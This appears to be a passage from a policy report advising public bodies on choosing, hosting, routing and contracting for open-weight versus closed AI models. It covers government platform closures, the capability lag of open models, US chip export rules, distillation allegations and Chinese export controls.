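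The Army had already blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, and some AI companies had argued that the Air Force was wasting money on something it could buy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The magazine adds that the Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT used, but that they reportedly included Gemini and Claude. The case therefore offers evidence about running a government platform, but little evidence about open-weight models.

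It does show how much work such a platform involves. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) mentions an outside security service that watched for attacks, an operations team of engineers and developers, officials who authorised the system, and a team that attacked it to find weaknesses. Despite this work and the government's control of the platform, users were not allowed to enter personal or health information, so a benefits office could not have used NIPRGPT for its case files. Before paying for a government cloud or its own servers, an office should get written confirmation that it may put its actual records there.

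Users had little time to leave. Their chat histories disappeared with the platform, and their uploaded files did not move to GenAI.mil automatically. When DefenseScoop reported the closure, the Air Force had not provided an export tool. Offices can protect themselves by keeping their prompts, test cases and document collections outside any platform they use.

In the UK, civil servants in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used an AI assistant called Redbox. According to DSIT's *Redbox*, they could choose between leading models and upload documents with markings up to "Official Sensitive". Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports that the government closed Redbox and several other AI pilots to prioritise replacing ageing computer systems.

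The Department for Business and Trade had been adapting Redbox for two years by the time the central team retired the code in December 2025 (Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to Assist*). The department renamed its version DBT Assist and kept developing it. It could do this because it had its own copy of the code and people who understood it, rather than only access to the central service.

The UK still uses AI elsewhere, mostly closed models. Cunéo and colleagues note that one government tool uses Google's Gemini to read old planning documents, and another uses OpenAI's ChatGPT to analyse public consultations. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public trials of an assistant for the government website, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions.

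Neither government gave poor accuracy as its reason for closing a platform. Similarly, only 17% of developers in Mozilla's survey named a model's performance as an obstacle. Open models reached regular use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools for running them. The survey covered developers in general, and public bodies may have stricter requirements. Still, an office that plans to run an open model should put as much effort into staffing and funding the service as into comparing scores.

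### Universities that host open models themselves

After six months of self-hosting language models for its users, the high-performance computing centre of the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg in Germany concluded that such a service needs a firm commitment from the institution and substantial investment (NHR@FAU, 2026). Its staff had run the service without institutional support and on top of their regular duties.

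The centre had no spare machines for the service because researchers' other calculations kept them all busy. DeepSeek V4-Flash fits on two of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, but NHR@FAU points out that it would take far more of them to produce the number of tokens its users already need each day. A successful trial on a desktop machine therefore does not show that the model can handle an agency's workload.

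Charging users would also have created new work, since someone would have had to approve every request for access. A ministry that bills its departments for each token could have the same problem. A fixed annual contribution from each department is simpler, but it gives departments less reason to limit their use.

French universities are pooling their AI servers through a group called ILaaS (Aix-Marseille Université, 2026). It had five sites in 2025 and planned to expand in 2026, with 17 contributors. Sharing keeps the servers busier, but members still compete for the same capacity. The group also gives them access to Mistral Medium, a proprietary model, alongside the open models they host.

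Germany's federal government offers a shared platform called KIPITZ. According to Cunéo and colleagues, it has ready-made applications for tasks such as summarising and translating, and departments can add their own documents or connect it to their own systems. This arrangement would suit most small agencies, with a central team running the servers and each department supplying the rules and test cases that only it knows.

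### Japan's comparison of domestic and foreign models

Japan is running the comparison that France left out. Its Digital Agency built a platform called GENAI for civil servants and began a large pilot in May 2026, which it plans to extend to about 180,000 people, according to the agency's *Government AI GENAI Official Logo Released*. Before the pilot, by September 2025, about 90% of Japanese agencies already used generative AI. One in ten of those used models adapted to particular tasks or data searches, and the rest used general models from the US companies Amazon and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026).

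The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* sets out a September to November 2026 trial of three Japanese models: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime. They run on the only Japanese-developed service in the government's cloud. Civil servants see answers from different models in random order, without the models' names, and choose the one they prefer. The foreign competitors include Claude and Amazon's Nova, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The results will inform purchases for the next fiscal year.

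Hiding the names prevents loyalty to a national product from deciding the outcome. But people may prefer a well-written answer that contains a wrong date, so the agency would need experts to check the facts separately. The agency would also need many comparisons. If staff preferred the Japanese model in 45% of 400 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 50%, so the two models might be almost equally popular.

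The agency also has an interest in the result, because it wants government purchases to create steady demand for Japanese AI. It could avoid suspicion by publishing the number of comparisons and the results for each task, including those where the foreign models did better.

Japan's Digital Agency had already chosen a domestic product for one narrow job, translation. Its *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"* announces that staff will get a translation model from Preferred Networks, and explains that models like this one suit Japanese expressions and writing styles. A government can support a domestic developer this way without using that developer's model for everything.

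### Building a national model

Hosting an existing model takes servers and engineers. Training a new one also takes researchers, a large collection of text and months on a supercomputer, and much of this work has to be repeated when the model falls behind.

Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. An office can therefore check what data Apertus was trained on. The model came out in September 2025, and its larger version has 70 billion parameters.

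Apertus is much less accurate than the best open models. In its developers' own tests, the larger version performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then more than a year old. The larger version fits on one large chip, and in September 2026 the best single-chip model was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so Apertus was presumably at least that far behind.

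The Netherlands set aside €13.5 million of public money for GPT-NL, a model trained from scratch on lawfully obtained text. The same sum would pay for the French eight-chip service for 45 years, though the Dutch money also pays for research skills and a carefully documented collection of Dutch text, which both remain useful after the model is out of date. An agency that only wants good summaries next year can get them for much less by hosting an existing model.

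Singapore's national AI programme takes a middle course. It adapts other developers' open models to Southeast Asian languages, and in November 2025 it released a version of its SEA-LION model based on Alibaba's Qwen. This is far cheaper than starting from scratch, and the programme can switch to a better base model when one appears. The adapted model may also inherit faults from its base, including political narratives, so it needs the same security tests as the original.

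A national model makes most sense where companies have little reason to build one. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. The case is weaker for widely spoken languages. Mistral's open Large 3, for example, already summarises German administrative documents well, and the German state did not have to train it.

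### Sending each request to a suitable model

An office can also use two models and send requests to the cheaper one when it is good enough, which is called routing. The saving depends on how well the software identifies hard requests.

Suppose the office in the earlier 500-case test handles 100,000 such cases a year, of which 80,000 are easy and 20,000 are hard. A host in the office's own country runs the open model for 4 cents a case, while the closed model costs 16 cents a case through its developer's service. The models' results differ mainly on the hard cases.

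| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 97% | 67% | 91% |
| Closed model | 97.5% | 80% | 94% |

If the open model handles all the easy cases and the closed model all the hard ones, then

cost = 80,000 × $0.04 + 20,000 × $0.16 = $6,400

errors = 80,000 × 3% + 20,000 × 20% = 6,400

The next table compares this with other ways of dividing the work. The last column adds $3 for each error, the cost of a correction in the earlier example.

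| Cases sent to the closed model | Cost of the models | Errors | Files sent to its developer | Cost including corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | 9,000 | 0 | $31,000 |
| All | $16,000 | 6,000 | 100,000 | $34,000 |
| 20,000 chosen at random | $6,400 | 8,400 | 20,000 | $31,600 |
| All 20,000 hard cases | $6,400 | 6,400 | 20,000 | $25,600 |
| 15,000 hard cases and 5,000 easy ones | $6,400 | 7,025 | 20,000 | $27,475 |

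With perfect sorting, the office pays 60% less for its models than if it used only the closed one, and makes just 400 more errors. Software that mistakes a quarter of the hard cases for easy ones still does fairly well. But sorting at random costs slightly more overall than using the open model for everything, and it sends 20,000 files outside the office's control for almost no benefit. The office should test the sorting on its own cases before relying on it.

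The files sent to the closed model are also likely to be the most sensitive. A claim is often hard because it includes medical reports or a family dispute. Suppose that 5,000 of the hard cases contain medical records that must stay with the national host. The closed model then gets only 15,000 cases, the models cost $5,800, and errors rise from 6,400 to 7,050. The office could have a caseworker check all 5,000 medical cases for $6,000, at two minutes each and $36 an hour.

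A language model shouldn't decide alone which files may leave. If it recognised 99% of the medical cases, it would still send 50 of them to the wrong company. A fixed rule based on the type of case in the office's own register is safer, and an auditor can check it. The sorting software must also run where the files are allowed to be, because otherwise the files leave before the software has sorted them.

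Some systems let the open model answer first and send the case on only if the answer fails a check. In the example, this costs $7,200 instead of $6,400, because the office pays for an open-model attempt at every case. This approach works well when a program can recognise an error in the answer, such as a missing date or a sum that doesn't add up, but badly when the model guesses, because a confident wrong answer passes the check.

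If the open model runs on the office's own servers, sending some cases to a closed model adds $3,200 to the bill and saves nothing, because the servers cost the same either way. The office would do it only to reduce errors, or to cope with busy days without buying another server.

Using two models also requires two sets of tests, and people with similar claims may get answers from different models. The simplest remedy is to choose a model for each type of work instead of each request, as Japan does for translation. A council could use an open model to sort letters and a closed one to draft public notices. Its data protection officer could then approve each use once, and staff would always know which company receives a document.

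## Planning for changes in the gap and in supply

A public body that signs a three-year contract for a model in December 2026 will see better models appear long before the contract ends. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have between them released a model every 51 days on average, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At that pace, about 21 more would come out during the contract. Open models will also improve, but nobody knows whether they will keep up or how long their developers will go on releasing them. The public body therefore needs a plan for replacing models as well as a way of choosing one.

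### How old the model in use is

Suppose an office picks the best open model available, takes d months to test and approve it, and then uses it for R months until the next one is ready. If open models trail by L months, closed models reached the chosen model's level L + d months before its first day of use. By its last day, that level is L + d + R months old. The average over the whole period is

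average age = L + d + R/2

For an office that always picks the best closed model, L is zero. The table uses Epoch AI's average lag of four months.

| Model and office | L | d | R | Average age in months | Age on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, slow office | 4 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Closed model, slow office | 0 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Open model, quick office | 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
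| Closed model, quick office | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The slow office's own delays account for nine months of its open model's 13-month lag. On average, a quick office with an open model uses more recent capability than a slow office with a closed one.

The second result depends on the size of the lag. The quick office saves two months on approval and three on replacement, so it stays ahead only while open models trail closed ones by less than five months. Epoch AI's stricter count puts the lag at six months, which raises the quick office's average to ten months, one more than that of the slow office with the closed model. With the lag of eight to ten months found on private tests, the quick office's average is 12 to 14 months.

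The formula also measures delay in months rather than in lost accuracy. The frontier has recently risen about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so the slow office's nine months of delay put it 10.5 points behind, more than the average of 8 points it would give up by choosing an open model. But the quick office with the open model averages 12.7 points below the frontier (8 for the model plus 4.7 for its four months of delay), so on this measure it is still about two points behind the slow office with the closed model.

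Approval is the first thing to speed up, because each month saved there lowers the model's average age by a month, compared with half a month for each month cut from the time between replacements. An office can approve the server, the logging and the rules about documents once, then test only the model when it changes. Replacing models more often means more testing, but the testing can be cheap. In the 500-case example, marking the old and new models' answers at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, or $1,200 at $36 an hour.

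Some work doesn't need a recent model. If a two-year-old model sorts letters accurately enough, replacing it would require a round of tests and might introduce new errors. The office should reserve its fastest replacement cycle for jobs that the current model still doesn't do well enough.

### Computing power and the US chip rule

Developers need large numbers of chips to train a model. US export controls restrict shipments of the most advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this practice. The US Commerce Department's export control office (BIS, 2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

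Under the rule, as summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip speed, and linked data centres count together. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800 on this scale, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on chips with about the same rating, which would be about five months on 760 chips. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3.

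Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule. The research firm expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and run finished models in data centres abroad.

Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A longer interval would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot were the only open developer and always released models two months behind, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the average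 lag would be

2 + 6/2 = 5 months with a release every six months

2 + 12/2 = 8 months with a release every 12 months

Other developers' releases would reduce the difference, but a developer with fewer chips might also be further behind on the day of release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

The rule probably won't affect the next few releases much, because their developers may have finished most of the training before it took effect. Zhipu may be an exception. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but The Business Times reports that the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, Zhipu instead released the much smaller GLM-5.4, which it says can match models three or four times its size because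 of a new design. If independent tests confirm that, better designs could make up for some of the missing chips.

The rule also affects public bodies that want to host models themselves. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned buyers. When ordering a server, a ministry in one of these countries should ask the seller who will apply for the licence and what happens if the US refuses it. Elsewhere, renting chips may become cheaper as Chinese customers leave. The Business Times reports that renting Nvidia's B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less a few weeks later. This drop is too small and recent to build into a budget.

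### How much distillation explains

Chinese developers may also fall further behind if they can no longer train their models on American models' answers, a practice known as distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development, and say it saves them much of the time and money needed to train a leading model.

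Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first releases of R1 and V3, so the two models could have contributed only to later versions.

The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but customers couldn't use it for most of that month, so it was publicly available for about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but those answers can't explain how it built the rest of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

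*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, includes figures on the scale of the campaigns. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are allegations, and the figures cover different periods. Moonshot had the most accurate open model in December with about an eighth of Alibaba's total, so the number of exchanges alone doesn't predict how good a model will be. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

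Kimi K3 does much better on general tests than on cybersecurity. In a joint British and American test of writing code to exploit software flaws, it averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters block such requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of this skill. That would explain K3's uneven results, but so would a developer putting less effort into security. GLM-5.3, which came out a month after K3, was only about four months behind in cybersecurity, so blocked answers didn't hold back every Chinese developer.

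The delay to GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence. One of The Business Times' sources blames it partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Zhipu had been gaining more than a little from distillation. But this is one anonymous account, and a developer that has missed a deadline has reason to blame its rivals. Distillation probably shortens the lag, but no published evidence shows by how many months.

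A forecast of the gap depends on how Chinese models gained their abilities. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide these abilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the US through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. They ask what would happen if American companies slowed down. Developers who rely mainly on copying would soon run out of better models to copy, while those with their own methods would keep improving and could catch up.

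Distillation also complicates the search for a non-Chinese supplier. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Brand and Lambert add that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron, and wonder whether the US order against DeepSeek will apply to it. An agency should find out whether it will before replacing DeepSeek with Nemotron.

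The new safeguards could affect ordinary customers of closed models. The US agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and to subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. An office that opens an account and submits its whole backlog on the first day might look like a distiller. It should tell the developer about large jobs beforehand, and include some cases with known answers so that it notices if accuracy drops.

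### Who will release the next open model

China's government may restrict exports of its companies' models. On 16 October, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Since the same day, companies have had to register some transfers in advance (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

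AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API. If China applied the controls strictly, a European ministry could still send its documents to DeepSeek's servers but might not be able to download DeepSeek's next model and run it in-house, which would better protect confidential documents.

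Brand and Lambert consider the alarm overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. They also mention the view that the government mainly wants to stop sales of Chinese start-ups to foreign buyers. Releases so far support their assessment. DeepSeek published new weights the day after the draft appeared, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. But once an approval system exists, the government could make approval harder without a new law.

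Developers can also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was once level with the best closed models, but Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, is available only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba shares the weights of many Qwen models but has not released those of some of the strongest, including Qwen3-Max. A public body that relies on one developer's open models should be ready for the next version to be closed.

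New American open-weight models would reduce the harm if Chinese developers stopped releasing weights. Had they stopped in early December, the best open model from a developer still releasing them would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the slow office, this would raise the average age from 13 months to nearly 16. Shortening approval from three months to one would offset most of that increase. Relying on American models requires Amazon, Reflection and Nvidia to keep publishing their weights, and Ergo had been out for only a few days.

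### Models that closed developers don't release

If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its strongest model for its own staff, open models could catch up with every model on sale while the company moved further ahead in private. Chinese developers would also have no access to that model's answers, so they couldn't distil it.

An office choosing between the models on sale could treat such a gap as closed, but it shouldn't assume the gap would stay closed. A company could use its unreleased model to speed up its own research and later release something much better, which would suddenly reopen the gap.

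### How each kind of supply can end

Customers of closed models can lose access because of a government decision. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the government's powers over such releases as a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

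The models were unavailable for 19 days, of which 13 were working days. An office that handles 100,000 cases a year, or 400 per working day, would have had a backlog of 5,200 cases without a substitute. If it had already approved the open model from the 500-case test, it could have processed all of them, but with about 156 more errors because that model's accuracy was three percentage points lower. An older closed model from the same developer might also have worked, but a dispute that affected the whole company would have made both unavailable.

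Downloaded weights don't disappear in this way, but other things can still go wrong.

| Event | Closed model through its developer | Open model at a hosting company | Open model on the office's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government makes the developer withdraw the model | Service stops | Usually continues | Continues |
| The developer replaces the model with a new version | Answers change, perhaps within days | Depends on the contract | Nothing changes |
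| The supplier of the service goes bankrupt | Service stops | The office moves to another host | Continues, but the office may need new technical support |
| The developer stops releasing weights | Not relevant | The office keeps a model that gets older | The office keeps a model that gets older |
| A law bans the developer's products | The office must stop | The office must stop | The office must stop |

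The last row shows the main weakness of relying on a downloaded model. The US order against DeepSeek required agencies to remove its products immediately unless they obtained an exception, and Bot Mutiny mentions no date when agencies might use them again. An agency in that position needs a replacement as urgently as Anthropic's customers did in June, and probably for longer.

Other Chinese developers could face similar orders. The September advisory accuses five of them besides DeepSeek, and Brand and Lambert note that Zhipu is already on a US list that restricts its access to American technology. Neither measure bars agencies from using GLM or Kimi, but an American agency that chooses one of them should still have a non-Chinese substitute ready. A country with no such restrictions might worry more about losing access to Claude or GPT.

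An old model also becomes harder to run, because the hosting software needs security updates and newer versions may not support a model that few people use. An office can keep the old software running for a while, but only on a server isolated from its other networks, because it will no longer get security fixes.

### Three forecasts and how to test them

The case for expecting a stable gap is that it has narrowed and widened before without closing. SCSP reads Epoch AI's data as showing a gap between American and Chinese models of about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 was five points ahead of Kimi K3. Closed developers move ahead, others learn how they did it, and the gap narrows until the next advance.

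The gap may grow because of the new restrictions. Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, are losing access to both rented chips and American models' answers, while their closed competitors face neither problem.

Open models have caught up quickly in each era, which supports the view that the gap will vanish. Kimi K3 may already score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose for programming and other long tasks. If the catch-up time halved again from 4.8 months, open models would match the first closed model of the next era in about two and a half months. But Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because the software around it is better and partly because benchmarks don't fully represent real tasks.

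How long it takes an open model to match Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, on the Progress Index will help show which forecast is right.

| Forecast | Observation that would support it | Lag to use in the formula | Average age for the quick office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | An open model matches Fable 5.2 between February and May 2027 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Growing gap | No open model has matched it by August 2027 | 9 months | 13 months |
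| Vanishing gap | An open model equals the best closed model on private tests, and open models stay level after the next big closed release | 0 months | 4 months |

A brief tie like Llama 3.1 405B's in 2024 wouldn't be enough to support the third forecast. The office should also check whether closed developers are delaying or withholding releases, since that would narrow the gap between released models without making open models any better.

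The gap looks more likely to grow than to vanish in 2027, because the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation began to take effect in the second half of 2026 and have not yet affected most releases. An office can prepare for this without giving up open models, since a model that handles its letters well today will handle the same letters equally well when closed models are nine months ahead. For benefit claims or other work that no open model yet does well enough, the office should budget for a closed model until its own tests show that it can switch to an open one.

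### What to put in the contract

A contract should specify the service the office needs and let either side propose replacing the model. It can set a minimum accuracy on the office's test cases, a maximum response time and limits on where documents may be sent. The supplier then has to show that a new model meets these conditions, and the office doesn't need a new tender for each version. The office should own its prompts, test cases and any fine-tuned weights, and connect its software to the model through an interface that several suppliers support.

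The same applies to hardware. A server that lasts four years will run four models if the office changes models every 12 months, or eight if it changes every six. Later models may not fit in its memory. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of GLM-5.5 would need about 1,500 GB, more than the 1,128 GB on eight H200 chips. A body that buys a server for today's model should buy more memory than that model needs or keep part of its budget for renting.

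Notice periods should be at least as long as the office takes to approve a model. DeepSeek gave V4-Pro users four days' notice before redirecting their requests, but an office with d = 3 would have needed three months. During the notice period, the supplier should offer both the old and new versions so that the office can run its paired test. The office also needs the right to reject a version that fails and to stay on the old one until it finds a replacement. If the supplier can't promise this, perhaps because a government could order it to withdraw the model at once, the contract should at least require it to pass on any warning immediately.

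The office should test its model on fixed dates as well as after changes. A contract could require the full test every six months and a check of a random sample of live cases every month. The substitute model needs the same test, or the office may discover during an emergency that the substitute no longer works with the current prompts. It is also worth running the substitute on real work for one day a year.

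Contracts should allow for prices to fall or rise. An office that had committed to buying a fixed number of tokens at a set price for three years would have missed OpenAI's price cut of July 2026, while one with no price limit would have paid the higher prices that DeepSeek introduced in August. A price ceiling, a yearly review and no minimum purchase after the first year would protect against both problems.

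The office should be able to leave the contract without a penalty if accuracy falls below the minimum, if a new law forbids the model, if the model stays unavailable for more than a set number of days, or if the supplier changes who can see the documents. The office should receive its prompts, logs and document collections in a format that other software can read, and the supplier should then delete its copies, including cached text. Where the law allows it, the old service should keep running for at least d months after the office gives notice, so that staff can approve the next model before they lose the current one.
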